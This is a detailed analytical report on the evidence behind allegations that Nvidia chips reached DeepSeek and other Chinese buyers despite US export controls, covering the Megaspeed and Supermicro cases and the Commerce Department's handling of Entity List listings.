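An investigator can check whether DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek attributed 2.66 million chip-hours to the main stage of training. Each chip would then have averaged around 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its maximum on the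 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for much of the training. A competent team can reach that rate, so V3 can be explained without assuming hidden chips.

The same arithmetic would work for H100s, however, because the H800 is just as fast on the calculations above. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, a paper from a Washington research institute, explains that the export rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply by slowing the links. DeepSeek's engineering is better evidence than the total, because the company described in detail how it had worked around slow links, and a team with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do that. This suggests that DeepSeek did train V3 on H800s, but it doesn't show what other chips the company owned.

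The figure also covers only one training run. CSIS notes that it omits the hundreds of earlier experiments that taught DeepSeek how to train the model, as well as the computing needed to answer users' requests. DeepSeek's own report also excludes the earlier research. The company could have done that work on any chips it had, and in September 2025, in material published with a paper on R1 in *Nature*, it acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work. The V3 figure does not include those A100s, so it is not a full inventory of the company's chips. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, the V3 run would have occupied about 4% of them for two months.

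Even a complete inventory of DeepSeek's chips would not show whether it had broken the law, because that depends on when and how it got them. Nvidia could sell H800s in China for nearly seven months before the US government blocked them in October 2023, according to *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank IFP. An H800 smuggled into China in 2024 would be identical to one bought there legally in the summer of 2023, so an investigator would need serial numbers, invoices and shipping dates to tell them apart.

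### The servers in Singapore

The suspicion about Singapore led to a court case there, though not against DeepSeek. In late February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would end up with servers made by the American companies Dell and Supermicro. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, and that the inquiry had begun with an anonymous tip.

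Singaporean media linked the case to DeepSeek, but prosecutors did not name it as the buyer when they announced the charges. Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, so the alleged crime was deceiving the seller, and prosecutors did not need to trace the servers to China to prove it. A conviction would establish that the men lied about the end user, but not where the chips went after Malaysia or whether DeepSeek trained anything on them.

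Nvidia attributes very large revenues to Singapore, which had fed the suspicion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*, the company answered that the figure reflects billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the products themselves go to places such as the United States and Taiwan. This reasonably explains the total, but it doesn't rule out diversion by customers who lie about the destination, because Nvidia's records would show the false destination.

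### Where the 60,000 chips came from

On 16 April 2025 the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. It accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers and copying American models through distillation. The committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) stated that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and might have got them by evading export controls.

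The committee took the number from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, the firm estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. The firm warned readers not to confuse this with 50,000 H100s, as some people had. High-Flyer's A100s bring the total to 60,000. Tom's Hardware gives the breakdown, and the dates of the export rules show how much of it was necessarily illegal:

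| Chip | Estimated number | Could exporters ship it to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, would have needed a licence no matter when they reached China. DeepSeek could have bought every other chip in the table lawfully, though the estimate does not establish that it did. SemiAnalysis has good contacts in the industry, but its numbers are estimates rather than sales records, and a prosecutor could not use them to prove to a jury that a particular shipment took place.

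The committee soon dropped its caution. Nine days after the report came out, *The Select* (2025), the House Select Committee on China's weekly newsletter, stated as fact that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other intermediaries, although the public evidence had not changed.

The committee wrote to Nvidia for information about its customers in 11 Asian countries, according to Claims Journal (2025). Nvidia's documents later showed the committee that the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and that Nvidia had proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a product for its own business customers. Moolenaar cited this in his January 2026 letter as evidence that Nvidia had weakened the export controls. But the chips he described were H800s, and he conceded that when the companies worked together, DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary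 civilian laboratory and was not on any American blacklist.

### Shell companies and the army

In June 2025 the executive branch made its own accusations against DeepSeek, through a senior State Department official who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The official said DeepSeek "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls" and was also trying to use American chips remotely in data centres there (Reuters report in the Taipei Times, 2025). The official would not say whether the evasion had worked and gave no details of the shell companies. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

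These claims are weaker than the headlines suggested. Attempting to use shell companies can be a crime, but an attempt does not show that any chips reached Hangzhou. Renting computing time in a foreign data centre was generally lawful in 2025, so that part of the accusation was more about a gap in the rules than a violation.

Three unnamed people separately told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s "procured after the U.S. banned Nvidia from selling" them to China, as NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* puts it. They thought the number was far smaller than the 50,000 Wang had mentioned. Nvidia replied that its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. Both accounts could be right if Nvidia was describing the chips DeepSeek used for its published models and the three people were describing all the chips it owned.

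The official also told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the People's Liberation Army, according to TVB News' *US official* (2025). Outsiders can sometimes read procurement records, and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, examined a number of them in October 2025. Moolenaar relied on its findings in his letter. He wrote that army hospitals and mobilisation planning units had begun to use DeepSeek's models, and that police forces were reportedly building them into surveillance systems.

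Much of this could have happened without DeepSeek's involvement. The company publishes its models as open weights, so an army hospital in Chengdu can download one, or pay a local contractor to install it, without DeepSeek knowing. A tender that mentions DeepSeek may just be asking for a server powerful enough to run its model. Proof of willing support would require a contract, a payment or DeepSeek staff working on a military system. The State Department official claimed that DeepSeek had given such support, but the US government has not published the evidence.

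BIS does not need that much to list a company, and the procurement records might well meet its lower standard even if every purchase went through a contractor. Moolenaar goes further in his letter, arguing that Chinese law requires every company to cooperate with state intelligence. If that were enough, BIS could list any firm in China, and exporters would learn very little about a customer from its listing.

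### The Blackwell reports

The most serious hardware claim concerns Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper. The US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell its main Blackwell data centre chips in China, so if DeepSeek has any there, someone broke the law regardless of when the chips were bought.

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had been using several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to its unnamed sources, intermediaries had installed servers in data centres in countries where the chips were legal, waited for inspections to finish, then taken the servers apart and sent the pieces to China. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of this and thought the scheme far-fetched, but that it would follow up any tip.

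The following February, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got them. The Chinese embassy objected in general terms to Washington politicising trade and technology, without confirming or denying the claim.

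The official added that DeepSeek would probably remove technical traces of American chips from the model before releasing it. That makes the claim very hard to test from outside, because a lack of traces would not count against it. Finding traces of Blackwell hardware would still support the claim. Satellite photographs could show a large building and its power supply but not the make of chip inside. The government may have evidence that could be convincing, such as an informant's account, intercepted messages or a smuggler's records. Outsiders have only one unnamed official's word until the government publishes such evidence or produces it in a prosecution.

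### The listing that BIS has not published

In June 2026 Reuters reported that the interagency committee that chooses companies for the Entity List had approved adding DeepSeek the year before, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms. *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (Malay Mail, 2026) reports that two people told Reuters the Commerce Department had not published the additions because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) also attributes the delay to politics. A listing has no legal force until it is published.

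BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that this was the longest gap in more than a decade. Sources attributed the halt to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who had reportedly tried to avoid listing Chinese parties since late 2025. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' question about the missing updates, but said it used many enforcement tools every day.

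The timing fits the trade truce that the White House announced on 1 November 2025, which also put the affiliates rule on hold, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*. But diplomacy may not explain the whole delay. BIS had already passed over DeepSeek in March 2025, when it listed 80 organisations, including foreign subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. R1 was two months old then, and the committee may not have finished its work.

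Chinese experts quoted in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called the reported pause in blacklisting the company "a positive signal". Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, urged the United States to stop using trade and technology as weapons.

### Whether waiting makes sense

The administration has reason to fear retaliation. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that American carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. On 22 June 2026, five days after the Reuters story, China barred its exporters from supplying goods with military uses to ten American companies. It was responding to Washington's expansion of a separate list of Chinese military companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare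 Earth, which are trying to build an American alternative to Chinese supply. Publishing more than 100 additions to the Entity List at once could bring considerably harsher retaliation.

A listing might also have little effect on DeepSeek itself. The company already cannot receive Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and Zhipu kept releasing models and raising money after BIS listed it. The main difference would be in access to chips such as the H200, an improved H100 that is among the chips open to case-by-case review, according to BIS's *News and Updates* page. Exporters can still apply to sell these chips to DeepSeek without facing the presumption of denial that applies to Zhipu.

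BIS could get part of that effect by sending "is informed" letters about DeepSeek to Nvidia and a few server makers, and the public might never hear of them. When a company wants a small number of very specialised products, a few letters could cover most of the important suppliers.

This would not work for the rest of the hundred, because suppliers may not know of them as Nvidia's lawyers know of DeepSeek. A distributor in Ohio, for example, has probably not heard of a trading company in Shenzhen that supplies parts for Russian drones. One of Reuters' sources argued that publication matters most for such little-known firms. Several of the companies awaiting listing had supplied drones that Poland recovered in September 2025, the source said. Officials had noticed dozens more selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. An American supplier checking any of these names against the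 Entity List today would find nothing and could ship ordinary goods without a licence, unless it had some other reason for suspicion.

Luck compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, the arcade game in which the player has to keep hitting. Kevin Kurland, the former enforcement official, told Reuters that the pause showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Their argument is hard to rebut for the obscure firms. The administration could publish those names and leave off DeepSeek, which is the name most likely to provoke Beijing and one of the least in need of publicity. Beijing might still retaliate, but exporters would learn something new from the listings.

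BIS resumed adding companies to the Entity List in November 2026. It listed seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Neither DeepSeek nor any company located in China was among them, although one of the seven is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported. BIS seems to have become more willing to act against intermediaries through which chips may reach China, while still sparing the companies there that might receive them.

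In early December, insiders made a more damaging allegation in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. They said that Lutnick, now commerce secretary, and his deputies had impeded investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and that Commerce Department investigators had turned to the FBI as a result. One source said that cases had "died inside Commerce". If the insiders are right, the department's leaders have held back the gathering of evidence as well as the publication of names, and the absence of a case against DeepSeek would be weaker evidence that it obeyed the law.

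## Megaspeed: investigating an overseas data centre company

Much of the dispute over Commerce's handling of smuggling cases concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power for training AI models and was among Nvidia's biggest customers. US officials suspect it of helping Chinese companies get chips that Nvidia could not legally sell them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against it, and no court had found that Megaspeed, Nvidia or anyone at either company had broken export law in their dealings.

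Megaspeed should have been easier to investigate than DeepSeek, because Singapore lets American inspectors in and the chips came from an American company that keeps sales records. BIS asked for the records and made an inspection visit, but the government has not said publicly whether any chips went missing.

### A company with Chinese roots

BIS lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny. Megaspeed split from 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, in 2023. Press reports put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at about $2 billion. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would buy about 50,000 chips, the number of Nvidia Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had.

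The split mattered legally because the chip controls depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Until the rules changed in November 2026, a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy H100s for a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. Nvidia could therefore sell Megaspeed any number of chips without a licence if Megaspeed was independent and Nvidia had no reason to think the chips were going on to China, but sales of advanced chips needed licences if Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent.

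Megaspeed would also have broken the law if it had shipped the chips to China without permission, but keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to a company in Beijing was generally lawful at the time. A Chinese AI developer can train a model on rented chips about as well as on smuggled ones, so if Megaspeed helped Chinese companies, as suspected, it may have committed a crime or run an ordinary cloud business.

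### From suspicion to an inspection

The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official chronology in a joint statement published on 17 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for semiconductor diversion turned up suspicious activity, which the departments did not describe. Ordinary export filings would not have covered servers shipped straight from an Asian factory to an Asian data centre, so the lead may have come from intelligence, a supplier or another country's customs records.

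In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia supplies many of its chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines, so its own invoices to Megaspeed might cover only some of the chips Megaspeed received.

By the time investigators asked Nvidia about Megaspeed, the inquiry had been open for at least four months, and possibly more than a year. They may have waited because asking would reveal that Megaspeed was under suspicion. In the meantime, Nvidia could keep selling to the company. After the request, Nvidia would have found it hard to claim ignorance if chips it sold to Megaspeed later turned up in China.

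Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. A company can do this without a vote by several agencies or any particular standard of proof, and Nvidia did so 17 months before BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. But Nvidia's decision did not legally bind anyone else. A reseller with Nvidia servers in a warehouse could still supply Megaspeed, and might not have known that Nvidia had stopped. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), published on the technology site Paktechstan, reported that Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner that November. The entry may have been out of date, but it would have reassured a seller who looked there.

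Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. In their statement, the departments called this an "enforcement action", although an end-use check normally gathers facts and does not imply that the inspectors found a violation. The departments did not publish the result.

### What the visit could show

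Inspecting a data centre is useful mainly when the inspector can compare the Nvidia servers there with those that suppliers delivered, so it made sense for BIS to ask Nvidia for records before visiting Megaspeed. If the server makers' records were missing or incomplete, an inspector might not know that some machines had ever existed.

With a good list of serial numbers, inspectors do not have to find everything. Fifty thousand chips would fill 6,250 servers of eight chips each. At ten minutes a server, one officer would need more than 1,000 hours to check them all. The officer could instead draw 50 serial numbers at random from the sales records and ask to see those machines. If a tenth of the servers had gone, the chance that all 50 would still be there is:

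0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about one in 200

The visit would almost certainly expose a gap that large. If only one server in a hundred were missing, which would amount to about 500 chips, the officer would have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of finding all 50 chosen servers and noticing nothing wrong. The method also depends on the serial numbers being genuine and on the officer choosing servers from the records, because checking only machines in the room would never reveal that others were missing.

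These figures are only illustrative, because neither department has described how the agents worked or which buildings they entered. Megaspeed also had related companies in other countries. The firms that BIS later listed include Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia, and PT Megaspeed International, which has the "PT" prefix used by Indonesian companies. A server missing from one site could be at another site, at a repair shop, with a lawful buyer or in Shenzhen. Inspectors would have to trace each missing machine to find out.

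A successful count would show only where the chips were that day. The intermediaries in the reported DeepSeek scheme waited for inspections to finish before moving their servers. A second visit at short notice would make such a move riskier, but the departments mentioned only one visit to Megaspeed.

The inspectors would have had even more trouble finding out who was using the chips, because a server looks the same whether its user is in Singapore or Beijing. The evidence is in the operator's contracts, payment records and login records, and a customer with a Singaporean name may be buying for someone else. Alice Huang could have answered questions about customers in her interview, but agents would have needed Megaspeed's records to check her answers. Even if she had named a Chinese AI developer as a customer, that alone would generally not have shown a violation in June 2025.

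### Two accounts of how the case left Commerce

The departments said in their joint statement that the Justice Department "took the lead role in the criminal investigation" after the check in Singapore, and that BIS continued to work with it. They did not say when or why this change happened. They credited the investigation to Commerce's work under Howard Lutnick, although Commerce had opened it the year before he became secretary.

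Eight days earlier the New York Times had published a different account, which Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes at length. The newspaper reported that Commerce investigators were well into their investigation of Megaspeed when it stopped suddenly in late 2025. They had received an email from Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, asking for information about the inquiry. Teter told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

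Agents often talk to companies during an investigation, but these agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their boss. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken government procedure and might taint the case. The newspaper's sources, who included current and former officials, said the case then moved quickly to the Justice Department to protect it.

This account comes from unnamed people, but the email it describes could be produced. The email would show what Teter claimed about Kessler, but would not by itself show that Kessler had given permission or what the two sides had discussed. The newspaper also reported that it was unclear why Teter had written. If its sources are right, officials transferred the case so that the investigation could continue. In explaining the transfer, the sources did not say that Nvidia had asked anyone to stop the investigation.

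EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) adds that the Justice Department requested the case from Commerce. This fits both accounts. Prosecutors might have requested the case because it was ready for them or because they feared that Commerce's leaders had compromised it.

On 3 December, CBS News reported broader allegations from insiders, who said Lutnick and others had interfered in investigations of suspicious Nvidia exports. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes passages saying that "dozens" of inquiries into alleged transfers to China had nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated investigators began sending cases to the FBI. In the New York Times account, officials moved one case because of a particular email, while CBS's sources described agents going around their own leaders in many cases. Both could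 have happened, but evidence for one would not prove the other.

Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Lutnick's spokesperson told CBS the allegations were "completely false". The insiders include former officials, who may have grievances. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had already quoted former staff complaining of "chaos" and "micromanaging". But people who worked on the files are among the few who would know if a case had stalled. The two news organisations heard similar complaints, which makes the complaints somewhat more credible, though readers cannot tell whether the same people spoke to both.

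The joint statement also has a weakness, because one of the departments that wrote it is accused of interference. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not identify the errors or mention Teter's email, so they left the central claim in the New York Times unanswered.

To defend their wider record, they wrote that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. They added that Commerce's penalties across all export cases had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. Neither figure is strong evidence against what CBS's sources said. Prosecutions could also rise if Commerce agents gave up on their own department and took their cases to the FBI. The penalty total includes large cases, such as those against Cadence and Applied Materials, which did not involve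 smuggled Nvidia chips. A list of the chip-smuggling inquiries open at the start of 2025, with the outcome of each, would be much better evidence.

Both sides agree that the Megaspeed case continued. Commerce worked on it for at least several months, and the Justice Department has it now. The two sides disagree about whether Commerce stopped leading the case because of a legitimate transfer or a problem inside Commerce. The date of the transfer would help settle this. A transfer soon after the June inspection would strengthen the official version, while a hurried referral several months later, after Teter's email, would support the newspaper's.

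### Nvidia as source and interested party

Investigators cannot easily avoid dealing with Nvidia, because it knows which distributors and server makers bought its chips, and its engineers may have visited the customer. But Nvidia also earned money from the sales to Megaspeed, and it could face penalties if it made them knowing that the chips would go to China. It therefore has good reason to want to learn what investigators know. Whatever Teter's motive for writing, Nvidia could have learned from a reply which records mattered most.

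The US Commerce Department has been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, helped Chinese companies evade American export controls, the New York Times reported in October 2025. Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

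Jensen Huang answered in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, published as *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He wrote that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information or believed that she was a spy, and that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with the government, but did not explain why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The halt might have been a precaution after the records request, which would fit his testimony, or Nvidia might have found something.

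Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was diverting them to China or planning to. Under export law, however, a seller's awareness that diversion is highly probable also counts as knowledge. Huang's statement could therefore be true even if Nvidia overlooked signs that should have made it stop supplying chips sooner.

In a letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche on 17 November, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers or middlemen after receiving evidence of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. According to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), the signatories included David Buckley, a former inspector general of the CIA, and Chris McGuire, who worked on chips in the Biden administration.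 The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter.

The letter cited other cases of smuggled Nvidia chips as a pattern that justified an inquiry, but such a pattern does not show what Nvidia knew about a particular buyer. The department replied that it does not generally discuss investigations, and that any it conducts are based on evidence. A source told NBC News that Nvidia was not the target of any existing national security investigation.

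On the day of the letter, Nvidia's board announced a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The company also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. A specialist team could notice that a customer has bought far more chips than its data centres can power, and could tell BIS before an agent asks. But the team's members work for the company that would lose the sale, and the directors who set up the committee brought Huang back six days later. An independent investigation would need access to the company's records, including the reasons for the "no sell" decision, and could not rely on the committee's conclusions.

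### The Entity List addition

Hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed now faces the same licence requirement and presumption of denial as Zhipu. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven firms were diverting advanced computing goods or would do so in future. It did not claim to have proved any diversion, and it did not identify any chips that had reached an unauthorised user.

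The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed maintains it conducted "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and argues that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about its business. Alibaba, whose Singaporean subsidiary Apex is among the seven, denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue every legal avenue. Some news reports described all six other firms as Megaspeed affiliates, but Apex's link to Alibaba makes that doubtful. The rule does not explain whether or how Apex is connected to Megaspeed.

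BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so it could probably have met the low legal standard for a listing much earlier. Agencies sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting the target of a criminal inquiry, but Megaspeed had known of the government's interest since agents interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. The freeze on new listings after October 2025 is a better explanation for most of the delay. The freeze affected many companies with no connection to Nvidia, so the late listing is weak evidence that anyone gave Megaspeed special protection. The timing does suggest that publicity mattered, because BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks after the New York Times story, while more than 100 other firms that the interagency committee had reportedly approved for listing were still waiting.

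The listing can make it harder for Megaspeed to expand, but the company can keep serving customers with the chips it already has for as long as it has electricity, space and working parts. Malaysia has tried to address this. Its trade ministry said on 24 November that the country's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven firms, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). This goes further than the listing, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology but does not prohibit Malaysian landlords from renting space to the firms. The advice could also make the chips harder to track, because if Megaspeed has to leave a building, BIS will need to find out where its servers went.

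Singapore's own investigation continues. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was in discussions with American officials and did not want companies to use the country to get around US controls. Singaporean police may provide the most useful evidence about Megaspeed's customers, because they can demand documents and question people in Singapore, which American agents cannot do on their own.

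### Congress and the missing records

Members of several House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee at a public hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had called the reported scheme to smuggle Blackwell servers to DeepSeek far-fetched. Huang was speaking about smuggling in general, and he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

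Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know how Huang had profited from putting national security at risk and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Investigators have not yet established that he did so. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas for members of Nvidia's board.

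Huang also disclosed that President Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure the board about his return. The Justice Department, which is investigating Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's largest former customers, answers to Trump, and its prosecutors may have to decide whether to examine Nvidia's own conduct more closely. Neither contact shows that anyone interfered with the case.

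The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could ask him for Teter's email, Kessler's correspondence with Nvidia and the paperwork referring the case to the Justice Department. The departments may resist handing over files from an open criminal investigation. They would have less reason to withhold messages between Nvidia and Commerce's political leaders, which senators could examine without seeing the evidence against Megaspeed.

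## Supermicro: prosecuting diversion and checking where chips are

On 8 December 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that Shao worked with two men from Supermicro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, whom they had charged in the same case in March.

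### Three men and an intermediary

The original indictment dates from 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment named Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* that prosecutors had not named Supermicro but that the company acknowledged its ties to all three.

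The alleged scheme depended on a firm in Southeast Asia that prosecutors called Company-1. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives there to order servers as if the firm would use them itself. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which shipped them on to China. False records led Supermicro's compliance staff to believe that Company-1 was the final user. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators used replica servers to deceive the company's auditors and to try to deceive Commerce Department inspectors.

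Because of its location, Company-1, like Megaspeed, could generally buy advanced chips without a licence as long as it had no Chinese parent. Sending them to China required a licence, which neither the defendants nor Supermicro had. One false statement about who would use the servers was therefore enough to make the sales look lawful.

Each man faced three conspiracy counts. Conspiring to violate the export control statute carries up to 20 years in prison, while conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. Conspiracy charges suit this kind of case because American agents cannot search a data centre in China. Prosecutors must prove that the defendants agreed to ship the servers illegally, but they do not have to find the servers.

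*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Sun had pleaded guilty and that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case in March. The December indictment charges Shao, Liaw and Chang with the same three kinds of conspiracy, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors added Shao two months after Sun's plea was reported. Someone who has pleaded guilty can testify against the others, so the timing suggests that Sun may have helped prosecutors, but it does not prove it.

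Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, as Viviani reported in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026). That is why the case worries national security officials more than ordinary smuggling would. But his business doesn't show that the servers went into weapons work, since someone with a factory and good contacts could also broker chips for a commercial AI laboratory.

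Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia had been charged as of 9 December, according to *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026). American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do in their jobs if they act partly for its benefit, and these sales brought Supermicro a great deal of revenue. Prosecutors may have held back because they allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro's own compliance team. BIS could still seek a civil penalty without showing that the company intended to break the law. Supermicro had breached export regulations before the AI boom (Gerut, 2026, in Fortune), so it could not easily plead inexperience.

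### What the $2.5 billion covers

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often use that total to describe the size of the smuggling case. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of these servers, about a fifth of the total, were assembled in the United States and diverted to China in one burst between late April and mid-May 2025.

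Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of servers reached China over the whole period, so the total could be far above $510 million. But they have not publicly claimed that every server Company-1 bought reached the country.

At roughly $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, $510 million would buy about 12,750 chips, and $2.5 billion about 62,500. Company-1's purchases averaged about $24 million a week over two years, while the diversions in spring 2025 ran at roughly $170 million a week. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements, which would have limited chip sales to Southeast Asia, were due to apply from 15 May 2025. The conspirators may have been trying to beat that deadline, though the dates alone don't prove it.

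### How smuggling cases come to light

Three months before the Supermicro indictment, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation led from Texas. Hao Global, a company near Houston, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had already pleaded guilty to export offences. Prosecutors said Hsu and his company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other men in connection with the smuggling network.

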